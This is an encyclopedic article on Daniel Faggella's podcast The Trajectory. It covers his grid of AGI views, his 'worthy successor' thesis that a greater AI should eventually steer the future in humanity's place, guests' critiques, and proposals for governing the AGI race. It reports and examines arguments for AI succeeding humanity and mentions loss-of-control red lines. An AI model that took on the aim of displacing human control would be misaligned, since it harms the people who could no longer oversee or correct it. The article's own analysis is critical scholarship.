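# The Trajectory: Daniel Faggella's podcast on AGI and the "worthy successor"

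## How the podcast began and how Faggella maps views on AGI (2024)

The Trajectory is an interview podcast about what should come after humanity. Daniel Faggella, who founded the market research company Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, launched it in March 2024 and hosts it. He asks computer scientists, philosophers, investors and officials what future they want advanced AI to lead to and how the world should get there. Faggella thinks such AI should eventually produce a "worthy successor", a greater-than-human mind that deserves to steer the future in humanity's place, though many of his guests disagree.

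Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. The One Percent Rule's *AGI And Decoding Destiny* picks out OpenAI's definition as the clearest: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* sets a higher bar. It requires human-level or better observation, prediction, planning, experiment and learning in every domain that people care about, including the arts. Faggella is mostly interested in intelligence well beyond either standard. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he spoke to John Koetsier about minds that would be to people as people are to earthworms. Such a mind is a posthuman intelligence, one that is artificial or descended from humans and is not human in any ordinary sense. Alignment means making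 an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what people intend or value.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to change and extend the human species. The article *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* treats the word as an umbrella term for optimistic visions of radical enhancement. Successionism is the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that handing the world over to it would be good. Unlike transhumanists, who can hope to survive in a much altered form, successionists can accept a future without themselves in it.

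Faggella finds the transhumanist hope of merging with a greater intelligence attractive but doubts it. He told Koetsier that he would love to merge but could not see what a human mind would contribute, since nobody consults goldfinches about criminal law. The most he hopes for is that the greater intelligence would, as charity, upload a human mind to a small block of computing hardware and give it a simulated trillion years of bliss, until it found a better use for the hardware. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports an interview in which Faggella expected humanity to "fade out" not long after AGI and wanted "a nice way of bowing out".

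### The business behind the show

Faggella earned a master's degree in positive psychology in 2011 and in 2012 founded TechEmergence, which later became Emerj. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Daniel G. Faggella, M.A*, he put money into it by selling an online self-defence training company for over $1 million in 2017. He was Emerj's chief executive and head of research from 2018 to 2025 and is now an adviser. Emerj publishes research and interviews on where AI pays off for large companies. It also produces marketing content for firms that sell AI and introduces them to executives. A notice for the 2026 event MGES lists Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google among Emerj's clients.

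On 11 March 2024, Emerj's long-running podcast, AI in Business (2024), announced The Trajectory, a new video channel, podcast and newsletter from the company, and ran part of the first interview as a preview. The guest, Yoshua Bengio, had last appeared on AI in Business nearly a decade earlier, so Faggella was drawing on contacts he had made through Emerj.

He could rarely raise the subject at work, though. He told Koetsier that when he has an hour with the chief information officer of Goldman Sachs, they talk about AI in banking. He also said that most senior people in large companies, including some with doctorates who have watched AI closely for years, find talk of a posthuman future crazy. He attributes this partly to honest disbelief and partly to reluctance, because they would rather picture their children at the family lake house in 20 years.

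Emerj's income is relevant to the show because Faggella's first question to guests is about the incentives of the companies and people with power over AGI, and some of those companies have been Emerj's customers.

### Launch and format

A five-minute introduction went out on 7 March 2024 under the title "Realpolitik on AGI and the Posthuman Future" (the Lifeboat Foundation's biography dates the show to April). In it The Trajectory took on three questions:

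1. Who holds power over AGI, and what incentives do they have?
2. Which posthuman future is humanity heading for, and which one ought it to aim for?
3. What should people do about it?

The second question is worded as though the future will be posthuman. Several guests who don't want such a future have had to reject the question before answering it.

Nearly every episode is a conversation with a single guest, and most last between one and two hours. The episode with Jaan Tallinn lasts 21 minutes, and the one with the futurist John Smart lasts almost four hours. Faggella puts the video on YouTube and usually writes an article to go with it. He has since added live calls, named the "Philosophy Circle", in which listeners can question the speakers.

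The dates below come from the show notes collected in *Explore every episode of the podcast The Trajectory*, which run to 25 April 2025. The episode numbers come from the list on the podcast's own hosting page.

| Series | Began | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Destinations | 9 March 2024 | 5 |
| Worthy Successor | 26 July 2024 | 26 |
| AGI Governance | 15 November 2024 | 11 |
| AI Safety Connect | 28 March 2025 | 2 |
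| Early Experience of AGI | after 25 April 2025 | 3 |
| US-China AGI Relations | after 25 April 2025 | 5 |

With the introduction, that makes 53 episodes. The tracking site Podstatus lists 56, the latest dated 17 April 2026. The Worthy Successor series accounts for about half of the total. Faggella billed its sixth episode, in October 2024, as the last, but reopened the series in March 2025.

### AGI Destinations

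The first series consisted of five interviews, released between March and June 2024, about which futures people should want and which they should avoid. Faggella had recorded at least one of them, with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, as early as October 2023. The notes to four of the five refer listeners to his Emerj essay *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he observes that people struggle to agree on a utopia but agree fairly easily on what a better world would look like, as the United Nations did with its Sustainable Development Goals. He argues that goals such as ending poverty don't help people choose between long-run futures in which the human condition itself changes. With the series, he tried to get people to say openly which of those futures they would choose.

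Bengio, the first guest, is a Turing Award winner, scientific director of the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms and, according to Faggella, probably the most cited living computer scientist. He had changed his mind about the risks of AI. Eight or nine years earlier, Faggella had polled 30 to 40 researchers with doctorates on the subject, and Bengio replied that the risk was not real and not worth thinking about even on a scale of a hundred years. By 2023, according to Obsolete, he was a lead signatory of a public statement that ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and a first author of a paper warning that "no one currently knows how to reliably align AI behavior with complex values".

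Faggella told Koetsier that Bengio gave two reasons on the podcast for becoming concerned about AI's dangers so late. The first was that he worked so closely with the systems, and saw so many of their failures, that he could not imagine them taking off. The second was that he had resisted the thought that his life's work might help to end humanity. Such resistance would lead a researcher to underrate the danger whatever the evidence, so the second reason matters for judging other experts' confidence, though nobody can check Bengio's account of his own past motives.

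In the interview, titled "Why We Shouldn't Blast Off to AGI Just Yet", Bengio argued that nobody can assume the first powerful system to come out of a race will be a good thing. He felt that people alive now deserve sympathy, as does other life. He instinctively favours openness in technology, but he has moved towards coordination between governments because he thinks releasing very powerful systems openly could go badly wrong. He did not rule out that minds beyond the human might one day take over, but he wanted any such change to be gradual and to keep some core of human values.

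Tallinn's episode, "The Case for a Pause Before We Birth AGI", followed on 9 April. He made his fortune with Kazaa and Skype and has long funded work on AI safety. Someone who wants AGI never to exist could support a pause, and so could someone who wants a superhuman successor but fears a botched attempt. Tallinn's call for a pause therefore does not by itself show which outcome he prefers, although the series was about outcomes. Faggella also asked him who on the UN's advisory body on AI had good ideas about governing AGI, and Tallinn named Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who became a guest in April 2025.

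The other three titles divide in the same way. "Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good" (Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET) and "Avoiding an AGI Arms Race" (Hendrycks) are about method. "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor" (Dileep George of Google DeepMind) is about the destination.

### The Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix

Faggella uses a three-by-three grid, the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix (ITPM), to keep those two matters apart. The notes to all five episodes of the first series refer to it. He also presented it in 2024 at the Beneficial General Intelligence summit in Panama City, where Koetsier and the hosts of the podcast London Futurists heard him.

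The columns stand for the future a person hopes for. Faggella explained them to Koetsier as follows:

- **Preservation (1).** Nobody should build anything that comes close to surpassing humanity, whether strong AI or a brain-computer interface. Hard international rules should forbid it, as with human cloning.
- **Progression (2).** Brain augmentation is acceptable, and so is strong AI, mostly as a tool with which humanity can learn and explore the galaxy. Human identity and values stay at the centre.
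- **Ascension (3).** Intelligence should go on rising past humans as it rose past fish and single cells. People experience far more richness than those did, and there is presumably as much again above people.

The rows stand for the means:

- **Controlled (A).** Very tight national and international regulation. Faggella adds that this need not be authoritarian, but that authoritarianism is the risk.
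- **Collaborative (B).** Treaties, the United Nations, the OECD and similar bodies, roughly the arrangement that exists today.
- **Open (C).** No regulation at all, with open-source development of any kind of AI or brain interface.

Faggella refers to the nine cells by code. The names in the grid show where he put himself and two of his guests.

| | Preservation | Progression | Ascension |
|---|---|---|---|
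| **Controlled** | A1 (Yampolskiy, at the edge of A2) | A2 | A3 |
| **Collaborative** | B1 | B2 (Bengio) | B3 (Faggella) |
| **Open** | C1 | C2 | C3 |

Faggella chose both guests' placements himself. He puts Bengio in B2 because Bengio favours coordination and wants a human core to last, at least for a long while. He puts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who appeared in a later series, on the line between A1 and A2. By Faggella's account, Yampolskiy thinks humanity will survive only if strict control keeps any far superior technology from becoming more than a tool. Yampolskiy also thinks that posthuman experience, however rich, would not be valuable, because it would not be human. Faggella calls him a good friend but disagrees with him about this.

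Bengio and Yampolskiy would be on the same side of the usual debate between "accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible, and "doomers", who expect it to end in catastrophe, but for different reasons. Bengio worries about what a race would produce, and evidence that systems were becoming reliably safe ought to reduce that worry. No safety result would weaken Yampolskiy's second claim, because it is about what is worth having.

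Faggella's own views are even harder to place on a single line. He wants humanity to give way to something greater, as an accelerationist might, but he thinks a worthy successor will not arrive automatically and that the world should perhaps stay in B2 for some time to avoid an arms race. On policy for the next few years, he is closer to Bengio than to someone in C3 who shares his long-term hopes.

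The idea of a political division over the human future is older than Faggella's grid. In 1973 the futurist F.M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, published *Upwingers*, a manifesto for an "up wing" politics in place of left and right. The grid's columns represent a similar division, and its rows add back the familiar question of how much governments should control.

Faggella offers the grid as a guide for conversation and warns against treating a cell as a permanent identity. Its most awkward gap, even for that purpose, is that a fixed position can't show change over time. Faggella wants B2 now and B3 later, and Bengio is open to an eventual ascension, so they may differ largely over pace. The grid also leaves out feasibility. Koetsier objected that control is hopeless because so much AI is already open source, and a person might agree with him yet still prefer A1. The axes are also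 not independent. Faggella concedes that people who want preservation drift towards control, since little else could stop the technology. It is difficult to see who would hold C1, which combines the hope that nobody builds the technology with a refusal to forbid it.

The third column also combines futures that Faggella would want to separate. It includes both an indifferent machine that wiped out humanity and a successor that deserved its place, because both would be more intelligent than people.

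People who do not take AGI seriously have no cell. Faggella says that he generally has to interview people after they have come to take it seriously, and that most of the executives he meets through Emerj have not. The range of views on the podcast therefore comes from people who already take the question seriously, which makes it poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe and worse evidence of what the public believes.

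### The political singularity

Faggella expects ordinary people to realise eventually that the most important political issue is whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers and, if so, on what conditions. He calls this moment the "political singularity", and discussed it with David Wood and Calum Chace on London Futurists. The term borrows from the technological singularity, the supposed moment when AI improves beyond human understanding, but it refers to a shift in public opinion, which could come before the technology does or too late to affect it.

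Faggella expects a political fight, and not just a technical debate, because he believes power naturally leads to competition and conflict unless people deliberately set up some other arrangement, as he argues in an essay on the international governance of AI. At the time, the United Nations and INTERPOL were inviting him to speak about near-term dangers such as deepfakes, and he hoped to turn those conversations towards brain-machine interfaces and strong AI within a year or two.

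The idea is imprecise as a forecast because Faggella's definition includes no threshold, such as a share of voters who rank AGI first. Two observers could therefore disagree about whether the moment had passed. Faggella was clear when he spoke to Koetsier that it had not yet come. He thought ChatGPT had made "a bit of an impact", but that most people would need a much bigger shock before they looked honestly at a future in which they would not grow old in much the same way as their grandparents.

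## The worthy successor thesis and the guests who tested it (2024 to 2026)

The ascension column of Faggella's grid includes any mind greater than the human one, whether or not it deserves to take over. His essay *A Worthy Successor* is about what would make such a mind deserve to. A worthy successor, by the definition Sutner quotes, must surpass humanity as a whole in capability, intelligence, power to survive and, "subsequently", moral value.

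Faggella names two traits that a worthy successor must have. The first is consciousness, so that things can go well or badly from its own point of view. The second is autopoiesis, a term from biology for how a system continually makes and remakes itself. Faggella uses it for a mind that keeps developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He and Robert Wright discussed both traits in *AI After Us* (2026), and whether it matters if an AI is sentient.

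Faggella wants a successor to have both consciousness and autopoiesis. A machine without consciousness could spread through the galaxy with nobody there to enjoy it, and a conscious machine might settle into one pleasant state forever if it lacked autopoiesis. He said on Sutner's podcast that "keeping the torch of life alive" would take a mind that could populate galaxies and perhaps escape into other dimensions.

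Faggella uses the word "potentia" for what the torch represents. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), the writer David Shapiro takes this to mean roughly "the spark of life", and reads Faggella as saying that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. The word comes from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who used it for a thing's power to act and persist. Spinoza's sense fits Faggella's definition better, since Faggella lists the ability to survive ahead of moral value.

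It would be hard to recognise a being that met the definition. Researchers can measure capability and intelligence, at least roughly, by setting tasks. They can't establish that a mind will outlast humanity until it has done so. Moral value has no agreed measure, and the word "subsequently" suggests that Faggella thinks it follows from the other three qualities. If it does, a test of capability would be enough. But he also requires consciousness, and a very capable machine might not be conscious. These two positions are consistent only if great capability brings consciousness, which is an open question.

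### The argument in steps

Faggella's case for aiming at such a being comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. If AGI arrives, humanity in its present form will probably fade out not long afterwards.
2. What makes life valuable does not depend on membership of the human species.
3. A greater mind could hold or create more of that value than all humans together.
4. The right long-term aim is therefore to bring about such a mind and let it steer the future.

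The first premise is weaker than the claim that humanity cannot last. In the interview that Sutner reports, Faggella said only that humanity would be "attenuated" if there were AGI. Someone could accept this and conclude that nobody should build AGI. To answer that objection, Faggella must also argue that somebody will build it anyway or that people will change beyond recognition even without it.

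Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), has argued for the first of these. He was the guest in the second "Worthy Successor" interview, The Trajectory's *Richard Sutton* (2024). In 2025 he set out his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in four steps: no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view on how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that succession, either to AI or to people augmented by it, is inevitable.

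The argument depends mostly on its first step, because a world that could agree to stop would not need to go through the others. That step is also hard to reconcile with Faggella's wish for international coordination in the near term. Governments that can coordinate well enough to avoid an arms race might also be able to refuse a successor. Without that coordination, there is little reason to expect a worthy one, since the winner of a race would build whatever it could build first. Faggella partly concedes this. He doubts that people will have much control over how they fade out, and hopes only that they can improve the odds of a friendly exit.

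The second premise has wide support, including from people who reject the conclusion. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational. A machine could in principle have those properties too. They agree with Faggella about where value comes from, but they think people should preserve humanity and turn to an artificial successor only if a threat such as climate change or an incurable virus brings humanity to the brink of extinction. The successor's job would then be to preserve human value and hand it down.

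On the third premise, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's essay *Superhuman Moral Standing* asks whether there could be beings whose lives deserve priority over human lives, as a human life does over a frog's. The most straightforward case would be a being with much more of something that already counts morally. For a classical utilitarian, that is the capacity for pleasure and pain, so a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a person might deserve much greater weight. Philosophers call such a being a "utility monster", and many take it as a reason to doubt utilitarianism, because the monster would have a claim on everybody else's share.

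Unlike a utilitarian, Faggella gives weight to capability and survival even if they don't lead to better experiences. The philosopher David Pearce, whose 1995 manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* calls for using biotechnology to abolish suffering, has also been a guest. The notes to Pearce's episode link to an essay by Faggella titled "Negative Utilitarianism Won't Take Us Where We Need to Go". Negative utilitarianism prioritizes reducing suffering over everything else. On that view, a successor that ended all suffering and then stopped developing would be close to ideal, but Faggella would consider it a failure.

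Even if everyone agreed on the measure, the third premise would not establish the conclusion. A person who would save a human before a frog need not think that frogs ought to have made way for humans. To get from "its life is worth more" to "it should steer the future", Faggella also has to assume that people should aim for the greatest total value, whoever has it. Many people would deny this. They think they may look after their own children, or keep their own country, without first proving that nobody else would use the resources better.

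This matters most if people now alive object. An impartial maximiser would count their objection as one interest among many, and a sufficiently valuable successor would outweigh it. Someone who believes in rights would say that people keep a claim to their own future even when something better comes along. Faggella's position answers part of this. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him as one of the more nuanced successionists, explicitly opposed to human torment and destruction, and he is in no hurry to hand over. But patience and kindness would not satisfy someone who still objected after a century of debate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also points out that his position remains open to digital species replacing "humanity as we know it".

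*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for a more limited handover, in which people give most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. People could go on living, with the AIs acting partly for their benefit. The proposal depends on testing the AIs by human standards before the handover. Faggella expects a successor's morality to be beyond human understanding, which would make such a test much harder to design.

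### Could people judge its values?

Faggella and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued about this in the fourth interview of the series, in 2024. Much of the written record of the series is Faggella's own show notes, but Aaronson gave his side of the disagreement in *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, and Faggella replied in the comments.

Aaronson has no attachment to biology as such and spoke against what he calls "meat chauvinism". He and Faggella disagreed about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Faggella said that the values of a future AGI would probably be as incomprehensible to people as human values are to a sea snail, and that people need to accept this. Aaronson thinks that principles such as the Golden Rule may be universal, so that every thriving civilisation would agree on them just as it would agree that five is prime.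 If he is wrong, and our descendants' morality will be utterly alien, he finds it hard to have any preferences about their future.

The second answer is a serious problem for the thesis. Calling a successor "worthy" is a judgement, and for now only people can make it. If people can't understand the successor's values, they have no grounds for preferring it to an equally powerful machine with worthless aims. But the comparison with the sea snail is wrong if they can understand those values well enough to approve of them.

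In his reply, Faggella held to the comparison. He suspects that minds thousands of times beyond ours would have many incomprehensible ways of dealing with friends and enemies, and that the Golden Rule is mostly "a mammalian thing". He added that he probably hopes Aaronson is right, because a fundamental moral truth might ensure people's wellbeing, but he is "not wildly optimistic".

Aaronson was less committed to moral realism than the argument may suggest. He told a commenter that he had never expressed confidence in it and only wanted to keep the possibility open. He added that humans are the only known animals that can understand complex numbers, yet complex numbers could still be a fundamental part of reality. The comparison shows that snails' inability to grasp morality doesn't rule out moral truth, but it gives no positive reason to believe that moral truth exists.

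A universal Golden Rule also would not guarantee human safety. Creatures that meet repeatedly and can help or hurt one another have good reason to cooperate, which may be why so many human societies have some version of the rule. A mind that had nothing to gain or fear from people might follow the rule among its equals but not apply it to people, much as people who believe in the rule still eat animals.

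Another commenter, Hyman Rosen, doubted that the question would ever arise. He would bet that minds thousands of times beyond ours will never exist, because the randomness of events and the resources needed to compute and gather information would leave AGIs as fallible as people. AI has advanced a great deal since he wrote that in 2024, and those limits now look less tight, but progress up to and somewhat past human level is weak evidence about whether a mind can be thousands of times greater.

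Faggella could avoid the problem by judging a successor on its traits rather than its opinions. People might not understand its values but could still establish that it was conscious and continuing to develop. The case would then depend on whether anyone can tell that a machine is conscious.

### Could anyone verify consciousness?

Aaronson speculates that humans may be special because nobody can clone, predict or rewind their minds. He has suggested that unknown quantum states in the brain could prevent this. Anyone with access to ordinary software can copy it, run the copy to see what it will do and restore it to an earlier state. On this view, a digital successor would lack what makes humans special, however well it behaved.

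Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, objected in the comments with a thought experiment. An evil scientist kidnaps a baby, Alice, at night, replaces the unknown quantum state in her brain with one he has prepared and recorded, and returns her. Alice grows up to become a theoretical computer scientist, marries Bob and has three children. The scientist could in principle use his records to make another Alice. Kosoy asked whether Alice is therefore not conscious, whether Bob should stop loving her, and whether she would suddenly become conscious if an explosion destroyed the records.

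Most people would answer no to all three. Aaronson had said earlier in the thread that he would change his speculation if evidence went against it. Kosoy argued that people have only ever used behaviour as evidence of consciousness in others, and that Alice behaves like everyone else.

Behaviour is much weaker evidence of feelings in a machine than in a human. Alice has a human brain and had a human childhood, so people have good reason to think she talks about feelings because she has them. A language model learns from billions of human sentences about feelings and would produce similar ones whether or not it felt anything.

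Susan Schneider, a philosopher of mind and the guest of episode 20 in January 2026, has tried to solve this problem. She and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test in which examiners ask an AI about ideas that come easily to beings with an inner life, such as a mind leaving its body or surviving death. Examiners must first keep the AI from learning what humans say about consciousness, because otherwise it could repeat it. Developers train today's leading models on that material, so the test cannot establish whether those models are conscious. Somebody could train a model without it, but the project would be large and expensive, and the model might fail the test because it lacked the vocabulary.

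The British cosmologist Martin Rees, the guest of episode 12, would accept a successor to humanity if it were conscious. Faggella titled the interview "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". In *Martin Rees*, Faggella describes Rees's belief that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligent design. For Rees, the tragedy would be a squandered future, and the loss of the species would matter less. Nobody can currently show that a successor would meet his condition. Stepping aside for an unconscious successor would be a worse mistake than waiting too long for a conscious one, because waiting delays something good, while stepping aside may leave nobody to correct the mistake. Someone who accepted Rees's view in full would therefore still have good reason to wait.

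### Guests who expect succession anyway

The series continued well past the episode with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, which was supposed to be its last. Episode 26, a second appearance by Ben Goertzel, came out on 20 March 2026, and the podcast tracker CastFox lists episode 30, with the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton, on 22 May. The early guests were mostly AI researchers and philosophers. Later guests included an evolutionary biologist, a neuroscientist and two cosmologists, and the conversation moved towards succession as a natural process.

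John Smart, who directs the EvoDevo Institute, believes intelligence develops through constrained stages, from chemistry to biology to nervous systems to digital minds. According to The Trajectory's notes on the interview, he considers AGI a transition comparable to the emergence of cells or brains. Sutton described a similar transition to Patel, from things that replicate to things that are designed. He thinks people can choose to see the machines as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

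The economist Robin Hanson has a gloomier reason to expect a successor. According to The Trajectory's November 2025 notes to his episode, he thinks humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilisations robust. He expects that without radical change, the present world order will probably collapse and a more adaptive successor will replace it. On Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, he argued that people should think of AI as their descendants, and that cultural evolution may be a bigger threat to humanity than technology.

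The successor in Hanson's warning could be a human society that had more children, held on to its customs, and replaced the present order without any AI. Adaptiveness also covers only one item in Faggella's definition, the ability to survive. A ruthless machine might survive very well without deserving to steer the future. Hanson could reply that values are worth little if nobody survives to hold them. That is true, but it shows only that a worthy successor must survive, not that the successor best at surviving is the most worthy.

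None of these three arguments shows that people *should* build a successor. If succession is inevitable, nobody needs to aim for it, and the only choice left is which kind of successor arrives. Faggella takes roughly this position when he hopes for a good way for humanity to bow out. It is more modest than asserting a duty to create a superior species, and easier to defend.

### Guests who want people to remain part of it

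Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI alignment, accepted the word "successor" in episode 15 but gave it another meaning. The notes to The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith* (2025) describe his worthy successor as a civilisation guided towards greater wisdom rather than a single entity. He does not treat AI as a replacement for humanity. In his view, people would use AI to understand their situation better before making irreversible decisions, and would take part in whatever followed.

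This would ease the difficulty Aaronson raised. A civilisation that changed gradually could check each step by the standards of the one before, so nobody would have to judge an alien mind all at once. A long series of acceptable steps can still lead somewhere nobody at the start would have accepted, but the people living through each step would at least have some say in it. Under Carlsmith's version, Faggella could also keep much of what he wants, including minds far beyond today's, and would give up only the idea that people must leave.

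Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google reaches a similar view from biology. He believes that life and intelligence tend to become more complex and interdependent through cooperation and merging, beginning with the earliest partnerships between simple organisms. If AI continues that pattern, people and machines would become parts of something larger. Faggella has doubted that a human mind would have anything to contribute to a merger with a much greater one. Agüera y Arcas can point to precedents, such as the bacteria that became mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, though those bacteria lost their independence and most of their genes.

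The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson discussed how humanity might act as a steward of evolution. In its notes, The Trajectory describes the aim as guiding life's transformation towards futures that stay "coherent, prosocial, and resilient", rather than freezing life in its current form. "Prosocial" adds a condition to Faggella's definition. An entity could exceed humanity in capability, intelligence and staying power and still treat others badly, but Wilson's standard would exclude it.

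### Is there a ladder at all?

All of these guests assume that some minds are greater than others in a way that matters. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica and the guest of episode 22 in February 2026, has long held a theory that puts this in doubt. According to his "principle of computational equivalence", from the 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other. By that standard, a brain's computations are no more sophisticated than those of a turbulent fluid. People rate the brain higher because its computations serve purposes they recognise.

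If Wolfram is right, no neutral scale ranks sea snails, humans and successors, and "greater" means greater at something that somebody cares about. But a machine that can cure diseases or win wars can still do things that a turbulent fluid can't, and people would have to live with the results however similar the underlying computations were. The principle threatens Faggella's third premise more than his first, because such a machine could still displace people, but its computational power alone would not show that the universe was better off.

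## The interviews on governing AGI and on the United States and China (from late 2024)

In November 2024, Faggella began a series on AGI governance, the laws, treaties and institutions that would control whether and how anyone builds AGI. According to the notes to The Trajectory's *Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race*, the series' main questions are how important governance is now on a scale of one to ten, what it should attempt, what it might look like in practice, and what innovators and regulators should do now. The guests' proposals range from banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) to letting industry go first.

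### Banning superintelligence

Connor Leahy, the guest of that episode, then headed the AI company Conjecture and later became US director of the campaign group ControlAI. In *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence*, an episode of the Modern CTO Podcast, he argued that banning superintelligence outright may be safer than pretending to understand it already.

Leahy explained on The Jim Rutt Show how a ban might work. Governments would make it a crime to try to build superintelligence, just as attempted murder is a crime even if the victim lives. National courts would presumably enforce this law. In the long term, developers would have to prove that a system was safe before building it, as with nuclear reactors. Leahy wants Germany to lead the European Union towards a worldwide moratorium.

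Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, because much of the work that could lead to superintelligence also improves coding assistants. A company could deny that it was pursuing superintelligence and train the same model. Leahy plays down hardware controls, calling the focus on them a "streetlight effect", which means searching where it is easiest to look. But an international version of his ban would probably need those controls, because inspectors can count chips but can't verify the intentions of another country's laboratories.

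Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, was the guest one episode earlier, in The Trajectory's *A Human-First AI Future*. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he argued for a global ban on systems that could outsmart humans, which would rule out Faggella's "worthy successor" if the ban were permanent. He also discussed industry lobbying and what citizens can do.

### Making people smarter first

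Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, appeared in the episode *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. As the blogger tsvibt (2025) understands the plan in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the world would delay AGI for some time, though not securely. Scientists would use the delay to make some people much more intelligent, and those people would work out how to align AGI.

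tsvibt defends the plan with the "reversal test", a form of argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of human extinction, and it would be an odd coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so more intelligence would probably reduce the risk. The first premise is doubtful for AGI, because a less intelligent humanity might never have been able to build it. Smarter people might also build it sooner, unless somebody enforced the delay.

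Time is a bigger problem. In the LessWrong discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a participant who works on gene editing thought scientists might be five to eight years from being able to create "supergeniuses", who would then need decades to grow up. Another participant could barely see how a ban could happen at all, and saw no way to get one thorough enough to keep reckless actors from building AGI within ten or twenty years. Brain implants could in principle help adults sooner. But *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, acknowledges that today's implants are nowhere near good enough. Scientists don't know how the brain encodes thoughts and beliefs, so they can't load knowledge into it.

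A sceptic in the same discussion asked why a person with an IQ of 200 should be able to control a machine with an IQ of 2,000. Someone replied that nobody would need to control a machine whose motives matched humanity's, and that the enhanced people's job would be to design one. This answers the objection if the enhanced people get the design right the first time. The sceptic also doubted that a long pause would be safe, since current technology might make dictatorships permanent. Yudkowsky's plan needs an enforcer as strong as the one Leahy's ban needs, possibly for a generation.

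### Red lines and the logic of a race

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants governments to set red lines and enforce them. In The Trajectory's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, he suggested that countries might begin with principles they all accept before moving on to harder matters. Chinese and Western scientists have already tried that first step at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which he helps to convene. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, they agreed on red lines that included a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. This ban is hard to enforce because inspectors may not learn that a system can copy itself until it has done so.

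Russell compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *The Hopium Wars* instead describes the contest between the West and China as a "suicide race", in which winning leaves a country no better off than losing.

A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 100 to a country, winning the race is worth 125, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice only when the chance of catastrophe is below 20 per cent. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that people who favour racing underestimate the risks and overestimate the private benefits. Correcting either error would make restraint more attractive. But if the rival is racing anyway, much of the danger exists whatever the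 country does, and holding back may only mean losing. Two governments that preferred mutual restraint could therefore keep racing because neither could see what the other was doing. They would mainly need a way to check on each other, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties.

Companies are in a similar position, which is a problem for Craig Mundie's approach. The Trajectory lists its episode with Mundie, a former chief research and strategy officer at Microsoft, as "Industry First, Regulators Later". That order would require companies to police themselves at first. They know their own systems better than legislators do and can act faster, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. Recent evidence favours Russell. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) described a debate inside OpenAI over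 how far and how fast the race could safely go. That labs are asking others to slow the race suggests they cannot do it by themselves.

### Acting before AGI arrives

Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued for a "multi-pronged" approach to coordination before AGI exists. Irakli Beridze, who directs the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the UN's crime and justice research institute, discussed whether the United Nations could help. The UN can bring governments together and collect evidence, but it can't compel its most powerful members. The United States and China, whose race matters most, can each veto enforcement by the Security Council.

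Chinese and American experts have been talking for years without waiting for a treaty, through "Track II" dialogues between researchers and former officials who do not formally represent their governments. Brookings (2025) said in January that it and Tsinghua had held 11 rounds on AI and national security since October 2019, meeting in third countries. A participant writing in Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* reports that such talks have continued quietly despite growing tension. The talks cover loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and biological threats, as well as more basic work such as agreeing on definitions.

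That is still short of an agreement with inspectors, and there may be little time left to act before AGI. Axios also reported that OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, were speaking openly of AGI's arrival around the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's definition covers only economically valuable work, so Xue's period "before AGI" could be over by that standard but last years longer by a stricter one. A treaty that took effect at AGI would need to specify which standard applied.

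### Could the United States and China verify an agreement?

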